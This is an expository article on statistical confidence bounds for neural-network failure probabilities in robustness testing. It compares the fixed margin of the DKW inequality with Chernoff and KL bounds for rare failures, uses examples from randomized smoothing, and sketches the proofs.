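# The DKW inequality and Chernoff bounds for small failure probabilities in robustness estimation

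## Turning a count of failures into a robustness guarantee

In machine learning, *robustness* is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when its inputs vary, for instance because a camera adds noise to an image or an attacker alters a few pixels. A common way to measure it is to run the model on many random test inputs, count the failures, and use the count to bound how often the model fails in general. Two theorems from probability theory are widely used to derive this bound. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the error of a whole estimated distribution at once, while Chernoff bounds limit how far a single count can be from its expected value. They give nearly the same answer when failures are common, but their answers differ substantially for the rare failures that most safety claims concern.

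### The failure probability

The quantity to estimate is the *failure probability* $p$: the chance that one random test input, drawn from a stated distribution, makes the model fail. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, build it from a trained network, a distribution $D$ over inputs, and a score $s(x)$ that is zero or more exactly when the network fails on input $x$:

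$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,s(x) \ge 0\,].$$

For an image classifier, the score is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, where logits are the raw numbers that the network assigns to each class. The score is zero or positive when some wrong class has a logit at least as high as the correct one's. Scores can also be defined for other kinds of failure. In one of Webb and colleagues' examples, a network gives steering advice to an unmanned aircraft, and the score encodes properties whose violation corresponds to a collision. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) starts from the same score and the same integral.

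The distribution $D$ is part of the claim because changing it can change $p$ substantially. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, tested a standard image classifier (a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10) with noise that moved each pixel by at most 16/255 of its range. The classifier kept 97.21% of its correct answers under uniform noise, but only 76.29% under a noise distribution they optimized to cause errors within the same limit. So $p$ for this network is about 0.03 or about 0.24, depending on $D$. A confidence bound cannot correct for a badly chosen $D$, and what follows takes $D$ as given.

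If we draw $n$ inputs independently from $D$, the number $k$ on which the model fails follows a binomial distribution with mean $np$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. The observed rate $k/n$ is the natural estimate of $p$, but it is noisy when failures are rare. With $p = 0.0001$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the expected count is 10 with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the estimate is typically off by about a third of $p$. Reducing that error to a tenth of $p$ takes a million samples. Webb and colleagues therefore regard plain sampling as too computationally demanding for most verification problems and use a different method.

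### What "with 99.9% confidence" means

An observed rate is only an estimate. To get a guarantee, the tester first sets an *error budget* $\delta$, the allowed chance that the guarantee is wrong because the sample was unlucky. An *upper confidence bound* is then a rule $U$ that turns the count into a number, such that

$$\Pr\,[\,p \le U(k)\,] \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for every possible value of } p.$$

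With $\delta = 0.001$, people report the result as "$p$ is at most $U(k)$, with 99.9% confidence".

That sentence contains two different probabilities. $p$ is how often the model fails across inputs, and $\delta$ is how often the rule would produce a false bound if the tester repeated the whole experiment with new samples. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) criticizes this nesting because it gives the user a probability that a probability is small. The nesting is awkward but unavoidable with a finite random sample, because any such sample has some chance of missing the failures.

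The 99.9% is how often the rule gives a true bound over repeated samples, not the probability that a particular bound is true. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) distinguish the procedure, which is random and has a known success rate, from the observed interval, which is fixed and either contains the true value or doesn't. Suppose an engineer already knows from a very large earlier test that $p = 0.001$. A new sample contains unusually few failures, and the rule returns an upper bound of 0.0008. The engineer knows this bound is false, even though the rule still succeeds in 99.9% of samples.

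In practice nobody has the enormous earlier test, so the slip usually goes unnoticed. It is also very common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read such results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a confidence interval, all of them wrong by the design of the test, and about 2% of the respondents rejected all six. Experience made no meaningful difference. (Other researchers have criticized that questionnaire, but studies with different questions found plenty of errors too.)

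The success rate also depends on the tester meeting the mathematical assumptions. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that these include assumptions about how the analyst chose which result to present. A robustness test therefore needs independent draws from the stated $D$, a sample size that does not depend on the results so far, and no unreported re-runs. A tester who repeats the experiment ten times and publishes the lowest of the ten bounds raises the chance of a false guarantee from 0.1% to as much as 1%.

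### From one threshold to a whole distribution

A pass/fail test throws information away. Behind each failure is a score that reached zero, and behind each pass is a score that fell short of it by a little or a lot. To keep that information, flip the sign so that larger is safer: let $m(x) = -s(x)$ be the *safety margin* of input $x$, so that the model fails when $m(x) \le 0$. The distribution function of the margin is

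$$F(t) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,m(x) \le t\,],$$

and the failure probability is its value at a single point, $p = F(0)$. The sample version is the *empirical distribution function* $\hat F(t)$, the fraction of sampled margins at or below $t$. If five test inputs have margins $-0.2$, $0.1$, $0.4$, $1.3$ and $2.0$, then $\hat F(0) = 0.2$, the ordinary failure rate, and $\hat F(0.5) = 0.6$, the failure rate under a stricter test that also counts any input within 0.5 of failing. Each threshold $t$ defines its own pass/fail test, and $\hat F$ collects the observed failure rates of all of them. For any one $t$ chosen beforehand, the number of margins at or below $t$ is again a binomial count, with $F(t)$ in place of $p$.

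*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a verification toolbox built on this idea. The score is the signed distance from a network's output to the edge of a set of acceptable outputs, negative inside and positive outside. This reverses the sign convention, so failures are at the upper end of the distribution. In one example, a neural network uses noisy camera images to steer a simulated aircraft as it taxis down a runway, and the aircraft must be within 1 metre of the centreline at least 90% of the time. The system did not meet this requirement. Using the empirical distribution function, the toolbox found that the corridor would have to be 0.9 metres wider on each side for the system to meet it.

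That second threshold depends on the data, so a bound that holds at one threshold fixed in advance doesn't cover it. This is the reason to use the DKW inequality, which adds the same margin to $\hat F$ everywhere and holds at every threshold simultaneously.

### Additive and relative error

Whether a fixed margin of error is harmless depends on the size of the estimate. An *additive* error bound puts $p$ within a fixed distance of the estimate, such as 0.005, while a *relative* error bound puts it within a factor, such as two.

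At $p = 0.3$, an additive tolerance of 0.005 gives a narrower range than a factor of two, 0.295 to 0.305 rather than 0.15 to 0.6. At $p = 0.0001$, the factor of two gives the narrower range, because 0.005 is fifty times $p$. The additive range is 0 to 0.0051, which is too wide to distinguish a model that fails once in 10,000 inputs from one that fails once in 200. The factor of two gives 0.00005 to 0.0002. For a system that handles a million inputs a day, the additive range means 0 to 5,100 expected failures a day, and the factor of two means 50 to 200.

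The same thing happens in the SAVER examples, where the additive tolerance equals the entire failure rate that the requirement allows. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.001 when they require success with probability 0.999, 0.01 when they require 0.99, and 0.1 when they require 0.9. Under the first requirement, a strict tester who adds 0.001 to the observed failure rate before comparing it with the limit of 0.001 can pass the model only if it never fails. At their chosen confidence, that example uses a sample of 3,800,452 inputs, so a single failure would reject a model that the requirement allows to fail about 3,800 times.

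If a sample contains no failures, we can't rule out $p = 0$, so we can't estimate $p$ to within a relative error such as "within a factor of two". We can still put an upper bound on $p$, and the question is then how close to zero that bound can get.

### Two kinds of robustness claim

So far the claim has been that a random input from $D$ makes the model fail with at most a certain probability. A much stronger, *worst-case* claim is that, for a given input, *no* change below a certain size alters the model's answer, including changes that an attacker has searched for.

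The first kind of claim does not imply the second. The ResNet18 kept 97.21% of its correct answers under uniform noise but 0.00% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of adversarial attacks, which Wang and colleagues ran with the same limit on pixel changes. Inputs that fool the network can make up a small share of an image's neighbourhood, and an attacker can still find them. To rule them out by sampling, a tester would have to show that $p$ is exactly zero, which no finite sample can do.

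A failure count can support a worst-case claim if we change the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts from an ordinary *base* classifier and defines a *smoothed* one, which returns the class the base classifier is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise is added to the image. Suppose the base classifier returns the same class for almost all noisy copies of an image. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the noisy copies shift too, but their new distribution overlaps heavily with the old one, so the share assigned to that class can fall only by a limited amount. As long as the share stays above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same. The paper calculates exactly how large a shift is safe. This *certified radius* depends on the noise level and the share for the original image, and for a fixed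 noise level it grows without limit as that share approaches 1.

Nobody can compute the vote share exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from a sample. A failure is a noisy copy on which the base classifier returns anything other than the top class. If the probability of failure is $p$, the vote share is $1 - p$, and an upper confidence bound on $p$ gives a radius that holds with the same confidence. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and a separate 100,000 to estimate its share, with an error budget of 0.001 (usually written $\alpha$ in smoothing papers). If the bound on $p$ is correct, the guarantee holds for every perturbation inside the radius, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from sampling the noise.

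That doubt applies to each image separately. Cohen and colleagues certified the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, and an allowed error probability of 0.001 per image means up to ten false certificates on average. Sampling also takes time. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, took 110 seconds.

### The running example

Both kinds of claim use a count of $k$ failures in $n$ samples to compute an upper bound on the failure probability $p$. Using the settings from Cohen and colleagues, $n = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, we can compare the bounds for no failures and for 10 failures. The samples can be random inputs to a deployed model, in which case the bound limits its failure rate, or noisy copies of one image, in which case the bound determines a certified radius.

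Neither observed rate, 0 or 0.0001, can serve as the guarantee. A model that fails on average once in 100,000 inputs still has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure, and ten failures could easily come from a model whose expected count is 13 or 14. The guarantee must therefore add a margin for chance to the observed rate. The choice between the DKW inequality and a Chernoff bound determines how large that margin must be when failures are this rare.

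## The DKW inequality and its fixed margin

The DKW inequality limits the largest gap between the empirical distribution function $\hat F$ and the true distribution function $F$. For $n$ independent draws and any $\varepsilon > 0$, its one-sided form is

$$\Pr\Big[\,\sup_t\,\big(F(t)-\hat F(t)\big) > \varepsilon\,\Big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\sup_t$ means the largest value over all thresholds $t$. If we set the right-hand side equal to the error budget $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, we get the *DKW margin*

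$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound $F(t) \le \hat F(t) + \varepsilon$ holds at every threshold simultaneously. At $t = 0$ this is an upper confidence bound on the failure probability, $p \le k/n + \varepsilon$. The margin $\varepsilon$ depends only on $n$ and $\delta$, not on the threshold, the failure count or the shape of $F$.

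The same inequality holds for gaps in the other direction, $\hat F(t) - F(t)$, and gives lower bounds. A tester who wants both directions splits $\delta$ equally between them, which replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(2/\delta)$. In the running example ($n = 100{,}000$, $\delta = 0.001$), the margin is 0.00588 for one side and 0.00616 for two, which is only about 5% larger.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the two-sided form to bound quantiles and tail averages of a system's behaviour from random samples. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues sample 3,800,452 inputs, the smallest $n$ for which the two-sided formula gives a margin of at most 0.001 at $\delta = 0.001$.

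### From an unspecified constant to a sharp one

In 1933 Glivenko and Cantelli proved that the largest gap between $\hat F$ and $F$ shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but their theorem doesn't give a bound for any particular sample size. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956) proved in *Asymptotic Minimax Character of the Sample Distribution Function* that, with $n$ samples, the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $C e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is an unspecified constant. They proved this as a lemma, and mainly wanted to show that, for large samples, no other estimator of $F$ has a smaller worst-case error than $\hat F$.

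A certificate needs a known constant $C$, because its margin is $\sqrt{\ln(C/\delta)/(2n)}$. Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured in 1958 that $C = 1$ is enough for the one-sided inequality. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved this for $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} \le 1/2$, which amounts to $\delta \le 1/2$, and showed that $C = 2$ works for the two-sided inequality without any condition. Neither constant can be smaller. The condition $\delta \le 1/2$ doesn't matter in practice, because a guarantee that may be wrong more than half the time isn't useful.

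Massart's proof is long and technical, and one printed step in it is wrong. Dudley's *The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequality with Sharp Constant* (2011) points out that the step infers that one function is increasing from the false claim that another is. Dudley and Massart both checked numerically that the first function does increase over the relevant range, but as of September 2011 neither seemed to have a rigorous proof.

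This probably never cast much doubt on the theorem itself, and *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) now avoids the step with a different proof that works for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The condition $\delta \le 1/2$ is therefore no longer necessary. The new bound is also slightly smaller than Massart's, by about 0.005% in the running example.

### Why one margin fits every distribution

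The inequality holds for all distributions, which matters because nobody knows the distribution of a neural network's safety margins in advance. We can reduce every case to uniform random numbers. If $V$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and $X$ is the smallest $x$ with $F(x) \ge V$, then $X \le t$ exactly when $V \le F(t)$. This happens with probability $F(t)$, so $X$ has the distribution function $F$.

We can therefore treat every sampled safety margin as if it came from a uniform number in this way. The number of sampled values at or below $t$ equals the number of uniform numbers at or below $F(t)$. If $\hat G$ is the empirical distribution function of the uniform numbers, then

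$$\hat F(t) - F(t) = \hat G(u) - u, \qquad u = F(t).$$

The gap at threshold $t$ is the gap at position $u$ in a uniform sample. Changing $F$ stretches or squeezes the horizontal axis but does not change the heights of the gaps. MIT's *Empirical Distribution Functions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tests, and the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Test* (2012) adds that if $F$ has jumps, it skips some positions $u$, so the largest gap can shrink but not grow. It is therefore enough to prove the inequality for uniform samples.

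In robustness estimation, the position $u$ is the true failure rate of the test at threshold $t$. For example, $u = 0.5$ for a strict test that the model fails half the time, and $u = 0.0001$ for a test that it fails once in 10,000 inputs.

A pass/fail record is the extreme case of a distribution with jumps. If the tester records 0 for a failure and 1 for a pass, $p$ is the only value $F$ takes strictly between 0 and 1, so the only gap is at $u = p$. The DKW inequality is still valid, but its margin also has to cover every other $u$, where there is no gap to bound.

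### The idea of the proof

Reeve turns the uniform sample into a fair game. Let $N(u)$ be the number of sampled points at or below $u$. Start at $u = 1$, where $N(1) = n$, and move down. If $m$ points lie at or below $u_1$, then each of them also lies at or below a smaller $u_0$ with probability $u_0/u_1$, independently of the others, so $N(u_0)$ is a binomial count with $m$ trials. Now fix a number $\lambda > 0$ and define

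$$M(u) = \frac{1}{(1+\lambda)^n}\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{u}\right)^{N(u)}.$$

At the start $M(1) = 1$. For the step from $u_1$ to $u_0$, the binomial distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{u_0}\right)^{N(u_0)} \,\middle|\, N(u_1) = m\right] = \left(1+\frac{u_0}{u_1}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{u_0}\right)^m = \left(1+\frac{\lambda}{u_1}\right)^m,$$

so on average $M$ doesn't change. It behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and only plays fair games (mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*). By a theorem of Doob, this gambler's chance of *ever* reaching a fortune of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.001$, the chance of turning one dollar into a thousand at any point in the game is at most one in a thousand.

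The word "ever" is what makes the guarantee simultaneous, because the game passes through every $u$ on its way down. Taking logarithms in $M(u) < 1/\delta$, we get that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{N(u)}{n} < \frac{\ln(1+\lambda) + \ln(1/\delta)/n}{\ln(1+\lambda/u)} \quad\text{for all } u.$$

For any single $u$, the best choice of $\lambda$ turns this into the Chernoff bound for the count at that $u$. The best $\lambda$ varies with $u$, but the game requires one $\lambda$ for all $u$. Reeve picks the $\lambda$ that is best for the least favourable $u$, which is close to $1/2$, and shows that this choice allows no larger gap at any other $u$. The Chernoff bound at the least favourable $u$ allows a gap of at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which is the DKW margin. Replacing every sampled $V$ with $1 - V$ gives the same result for gaps in the other direction.

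So the DKW inequality gives every failure rate the margin that a single count needs when the model fails about half the time.

### Where the inequality is tight

The scaled gap $\sqrt n\,(\hat G(u) - u)$ shows why the constant can't be smaller. At a fixed $u$, it has mean zero and variance $u(1-u)$. As $n$ grows, the whole curve behaves increasingly like a *Brownian bridge*, which is a Brownian motion conditioned to return to zero at time 1. The curve is zero at both ends because all sampled points lie between 0 and 1. The scaled gap's standard deviation is 0.5 at $u = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $u = 0.0001$.

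The probability that a Brownian bridge reaches a height $x$ is exactly $e^{-2x^2}$. In the standard derivation, a Brownian path that reaches $x$ and ends at 0 is reflected after its first visit to $x$, so that it ends at $2x$. Every path that ends at $2x$ must cross $x$, so the two kinds of path correspond one to one. The probability is therefore the normal density at $2x$ divided by the normal density at 0, which is $e^{-(2x)^2/2}$. With $x = \varepsilon\sqrt n$, this is the right-hand side of the DKW inequality. Multiplying it by a constant below 1 would make the inequality false for large samples.

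The bound is also very accurate for finite samples. Dudley quotes Smirnov's correction, which puts the true probability for a continuous $F$ at approximately $e^{-2x^2}\big(1 - 2x/(3\sqrt n)\big)$. In the running example $x = 1.86$, and the correction changes the probability that the band fails from 0.001 to about 0.000996. Even with 40 samples, the DKW margin for a two-sided band at $\delta = 0.05$ is 0.215, close to the tabulated 0.210 cited in MIT's notes.

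All of this concerns the largest gap *anywhere*, which does not usually occur near the middle, even though the variance is greatest there. Lévy showed that the position of a Brownian bridge's highest point is uniform on $[0,1]$. *Time and place of the maximum for one-dimensional diffusion bridges and meanders* (2018) counts this among the early counter-intuitive findings in the area, and *The Brownian Bridge Joint Max Position Distribution* (2018) gives a short argument for it. If we cut a bridge at any point, swap the two pieces and shift the path vertically so that it starts at zero again, the result is another Brownian bridge. The swap moves the highest point by the length of the other piece, and since we can cut anywhere, no position can be more likely than another.

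The highest point of a typical bridge is low, though. Half of all bridges never rise above 0.59. A guarantee with $\delta = 0.001$ fails only when the path rises above 1.86, and paths that high do peak near the middle. The joint density of the height $a$ and the position $u$ of the maximum contains the factor

$$\exp\left(-\frac{a^2}{2u(1-u)}\right),$$

which penalizes a high maximum much more heavily near the ends. A height of 1.86 is 3.7 standard deviations at $u = 0.5$, 6.2 at $u = 0.1$ and 18.7 at $u = 0.01$.

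We can calculate how the budget of 0.001 is divided by using a formula in Dudley's notes for when a bridge first reaches a given height. The chance that it reaches 1.86 before $u = 0.25$ is about 0.000025, or 2.5% of the budget. By symmetry, the last quarter also accounts for 2.5%. So in at least 95% of the cases where the DKW guarantee is violated, it is violated only for tests that the model fails between 25% and 75% of the time. For tests with a failure rate below 10%, the chance of a violation is less than a millionth of the budget.

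Maillard (2020), in *Local Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz confidence bands*, reached the same conclusion without the Brownian approximation. He derived exact formulas for the probability that the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ somewhere in a chosen range of $u$ and compared them with Massart's bound. The bound matches them very closely over the full range from 0 to 1 but is conservative over a short range at either end.

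The DKW band gives little information in the tails because its width is fixed, and a sharper constant wouldn't change that. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band replaces the DKW margin with the exact value for each sample size, yet Dümbgen and Wellner (2023), in *A New Approach to Tests and Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, write that such bands "give little or no information in the tails". *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) likewise notes that the DKW band is as wide at the smallest observation as at the median, and that bands of variable width can be much narrower at both ends.

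### The floor under every certificate

For the running example, we can compare the one-sided margin of 0.00588 with the actual noise in the observed rate $k/n$:

| True failure probability $p$ | Standard deviation of $k/n$ | DKW margin in standard deviations | DKW margin relative to $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00158 | 3.7 | 1.2% of $p$ |
| 0.1 | 0.00095 | 6.2 | 5.9% of $p$ |
| 0.01 | 0.00031 | 18.7 | 59% of $p$ |
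| 0.001 | 0.00010 | 59 | 5.9 times $p$ |
| 0.0001 | 0.000032 | 186 | 59 times $p$ |

For a single threshold, a 99.9% upper bound based on the normal approximation is about 3.1 standard deviations above the estimate. The DKW margin, which covers all thresholds at once, is only 20% wider than this at $p = 0.5$ but 60 times wider at $p = 0.0001$.

The bound $k/n + \varepsilon$ can't fall below $\varepsilon$, because $k$ can't be negative. With no failures in 100,000 samples, the DKW inequality certifies a failure probability of at most 0.00588, or one failure in 170 inputs. With 10 failures, the bound rises only to 0.00598, because the margin $\varepsilon$ is already equivalent to 588 failures.

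This bound is far weaker than the data allow. If a model failed on one in 170 inputs, the probability of it passing 100,000 tests without a failure would be about $10^{-256}$. The error budget only requires us to rule out values of $p$ for which that probability is below one in a thousand. If the true $p$ is below 0.00588, the DKW bound holds for every possible sample, so the 0.1% risk of a false guarantee that the tester accepted goes unused at this threshold.

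The lower bound $k/n - \varepsilon$ has the same defect. It is still below zero after 587 failures in 100,000 tests, so it can't rule out $p = 0$, even though a single failure proves that $p$ is positive.

Accepting more risk doesn't remove the floor, because the margin depends on $\delta$ only through the square root of a logarithm. At $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is still 0.0039. Even at $\delta = 0.5$, which allows a 50% chance of error, a tester couldn't certify a failure probability below 0.0019.

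That leaves the sample size. The margin shrinks with $\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times the samples: 400,000 for a margin of 0.0029. To certify $p \le q$ at all, a tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2q^2},$$

and this assumes that the model never fails during the test. At $\delta = 0.001$, that means about 35,000 samples for $q = 0.01$, 3.5 million for $q = 0.001$ and 345 million for $q = 0.0001$. A model that fails at half the permitted rate typically needs about four times as many, because the margin then has to fit into the other half.

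These sample sizes are impractical for randomized smoothing. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet, processing 345 million noisy copies of a single photograph would take more than four days.

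## Chernoff bounds and why they shrink with the probability

The DKW margin is wide because it has to cover tests that the model fails half the time. A tester who only wants to bound the failure probability $p$ at one threshold, chosen in advance, can avoid this. The failure count is then a single binomial count, so we can calculate directly which values of $p$ it rules out.

For each candidate value of the failure probability $p$, we calculate the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures in $n$ tests, and reject the candidate if this probability is below the error budget $\delta$. The largest candidate we do not reject is an upper confidence bound. A Chernoff bound replaces the exact probability with a slightly larger expression that is much easier to analyse.

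### The probability of seeing few failures

The derivation starts from Markov's inequality. If a random quantity $X$ is never negative, then for any $a > 0$

$$\Pr[X \ge a] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{a},$$

because a higher probability of reaching $a$ would by itself push the average above $\mathbb{E}[X]$. Used directly on a count, this is very weak. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to the chance of eight or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin and gets 5/8. The true probability is about 0.055.

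Chernoff's method, which he published in 1952, applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of the count. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, works through the case we need, where the count is suspiciously low. Let $K$ be the random failure count and pick any $\lambda > 0$. Then $K \le k$ exactly when $e^{-\lambda K} \ge e^{-\lambda k}$, so

$$\Pr[K \le k] \le e^{\lambda k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda K}\big] = e^{\lambda k}\big(1-p+pe^{-\lambda}\big)^n.$$

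The last step uses independence. $K$ is a sum of $n$ independent results, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the expectation factors into $n$ identical terms. (As a function of $\lambda$, this expectation is the *moment generating function* of the count, evaluated at $-\lambda$.)

The inequality holds for every $\lambda > 0$, so we can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. Write $\hat p = k/n$ for the observed rate and suppose $0 < \hat p < p$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

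$$e^{\lambda} = \frac{p(1-\hat p)}{\hat p(1-p)},$$

and substituting this back gives the Chernoff bound

$$\Pr[K \le k] \le e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p) = \hat p\ln\frac{\hat p}{p} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p}.$$

The function in the exponent is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between two pass/fail tests, one with failure rate $\hat p$ and one with failure rate $p$. Mulzer's *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (2018) describes it as the efficiency we lose when we encode data from one distribution with a code optimal for the other. Here we only use the fact that it is zero when $p = \hat p$ and grows as $p$ moves away from $\hat p$.

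For the ten coin tosses, the Chernoff bound is 0.146, well above the exact probability of 0.055. But its advantage over Markov's inequality grows quickly with the number of tosses. For 80 or more heads in 100 tosses, Markov's inequality still gives 5/8, while the Chernoff bound gives about four in a billion.

The Chernoff bound uses a separate $\lambda$ for each candidate $p$, whereas the gambler in Reeve's proof of the DKW inequality had to use one $\lambda$ for all failure rates.

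### Inverting the bound

Let $L = \ln(1/\delta)$. The Chernoff bound falls below $\delta$ when $n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p) > L$, so the largest surviving candidate is

$$U_{\mathrm{KL}}(k) = \max\Big\{p : \mathrm{KL}\Big(\frac{k}{n}\,\Big\|\,p\Big) \le \frac{L}{n}\Big\}.$$

This maximum has no formula in general, but the divergence increases as $p$ moves up from $k/n$, so a computer can find the maximum by bisection.

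For a fixed true $p$, the upper bound is false when $U_{\mathrm{KL}}(k) < p$, which happens exactly for the counts $k$ below $np$ with $n\,\mathrm{KL}(k/n\,\|\,p) > L$. If $k^*$ is the largest such count, every smaller count also produces a false bound, so the probability of a false bound is $\Pr[K \le k^*]$. By the Chernoff bound, this is less than $e^{-L} = \delta$, so the result is a valid upper confidence bound.

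Foong, Bruinsma and Burt (2022) point out in *A Note on the Chernoff Bound for Random Variables in the Unit Interval* that taking only the upper half of a two-sided bound gives $\ln(2/\delta)$ where $\ln(1/\delta)$ is enough. With no failures and $\delta = 0.001$, the extra factor of 2 makes the bound 10% larger.

The same bound also works for graded outcomes. Suppose a tester gives each input a severity between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic) instead of a pass or a fail. If $\hat p$ is the average severity in the sample, the same inversion bounds the true average severity. Among all quantities between 0 and 1 with a given mean, the one that takes only the values 0 and 1 has the largest moment generating function, so a Chernoff bound that holds for pass/fail outcomes also holds for graded ones.

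When the model never fails, $\mathrm{KL}(0\,\|\,p) = -\ln(1-p)$ and we can solve for the bound exactly:

$$U_{\mathrm{KL}}(0) = 1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{L}{n}.$$

In the running example this is $6.9/100{,}000$, or 0.000069. That is at most one failure in 14,500 inputs, compared with one in 170 under the DKW inequality.

### Where the dependence on $p$ comes from

We can trace this difference to the curvature of the KL divergence. Hold $p$ fixed and let a rate $v$ move down from $p$ to $\hat p$. At $v = p$, both $\mathrm{KL}(v\,\|\,p)$ and its slope are zero. Its second derivative in $v$ is

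$$\frac{1}{v(1-v)},$$

and $v(1-v)$ is the variance of a single pass/fail test with failure rate $v$. So the exponent accumulates one over the variance. When failures are rare the variance is small and the exponent grows quickly, which makes even a small gap between $\hat p$ and $p$ strong evidence against $p$.

Simpler bounds follow if we replace the variance by something at least as large. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) uses the fact that for $p \le 1/2$ the variance on the way from $p$ down to $\hat p$ never exceeds $p(1-p)$. Integrating twice then gives

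$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p) \ge \frac{(p-\hat p)^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

If we drop the factor $1-p$, which is close to 1 for rare failures anyway, the exponent becomes $n(p-\hat p)^2/(2p)$, and the inequality holds for every $p$. The result is the *multiplicative* Chernoff bound. Gerbessiotis (2025), in *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds*, writes it in terms of the relative shortfall $\eta$, between 0 and 1:

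$$\Pr\big[K \le (1-\eta)\,np\big] \le e^{-\eta^2 np/2}.$$

The sample size and the failure probability appear in the bound only through their product $np$, the expected number of failures. For example, if a model's expected count is 80, then taking $\eta = 1/2$ shows that the probability of observing 40 or fewer failures is at most $e^{-10}$, about 0.00005. This bound is the same whether the 80 expected failures come from 1,000 tests or from 100,000.

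To turn this into a confidence bound, we set the exponent equal to $L$:

$$\frac{n(p-\hat p)^2}{2p} = L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p^2 - 2p\Big(\hat p + \frac{L}{n}\Big) + \hat p^2 = 0.$$

The larger root of this quadratic is the upper confidence bound

$$U_{\mathrm{mult}}(k) = \frac{k}{n} + \frac{L}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2(k/n)L}{n} + \frac{L^2}{n^2}}.$$

This bound can be computed on a pocket calculator, unlike the KL form. If $k$ is much larger than $L$, the square-root term dominates and the margin is roughly $\sqrt{2kL}/n$, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the observed rate when failures are rare. If $k = 0$, the bound is $2L/n$, which is twice the KL bound but still of order $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$.

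The KL form goes through the same two regimes. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) approximates its margin as the additive margin $\sqrt{L/(2n)}$ multiplied by

$$\sqrt{4\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

With 1,000 failures in 100,000 tests, this factor is 0.199, and the actual ratio of the margins is 0.207. But the approximation comes from a Taylor expansion around $\hat p$ and is inaccurate when there are few failures. At 10 failures, it gives a margin of 0.00012 instead of the actual 0.00017. At zero failures, it wrongly gives a margin of zero.

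Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, describes the correct scaling as $\sqrt{p(1-p)L/n}$ when the expected count is large, shifting to $L/n$ when it is around 1. In the rare-failure regime, doubling the sample therefore roughly halves the margin, whereas halving the DKW margin requires four times the sample.

### Hoeffding's inequality, which people also call a Chernoff bound

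The name "Chernoff bound" causes a lot of confusion, because people also use it for a weaker inequality that doesn't have any of these advantages. Kakade, in *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds*, a set of lecture notes, introduces the KL form as the Chernoff bound and then, a few pages later, uses the same name for

$$\Pr[\,p - \hat p \ge \varepsilon\,] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

(in his notes, for gaps in the other direction). This is *Hoeffding's inequality*, often called the additive Chernoff bound.

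The name isn't unreasonable, since the proof begins in the same way, with Markov's inequality applied to an exponential. The difference is in the next step. Write $X$ for the result of one test, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Instead of the exact moment generating function, the proof uses an upper bound known as Hoeffding's lemma,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda(X-p)}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2/8},$$

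and $p$ has disappeared from the right-hand side. The best $\lambda$ is then $4\varepsilon$, which gives the exponent $2n\varepsilon^2$. In terms of the variance, Hoeffding's lemma replaces $v(1-v)$ by 1/4, its largest possible value, which it only takes when the model fails half the time.

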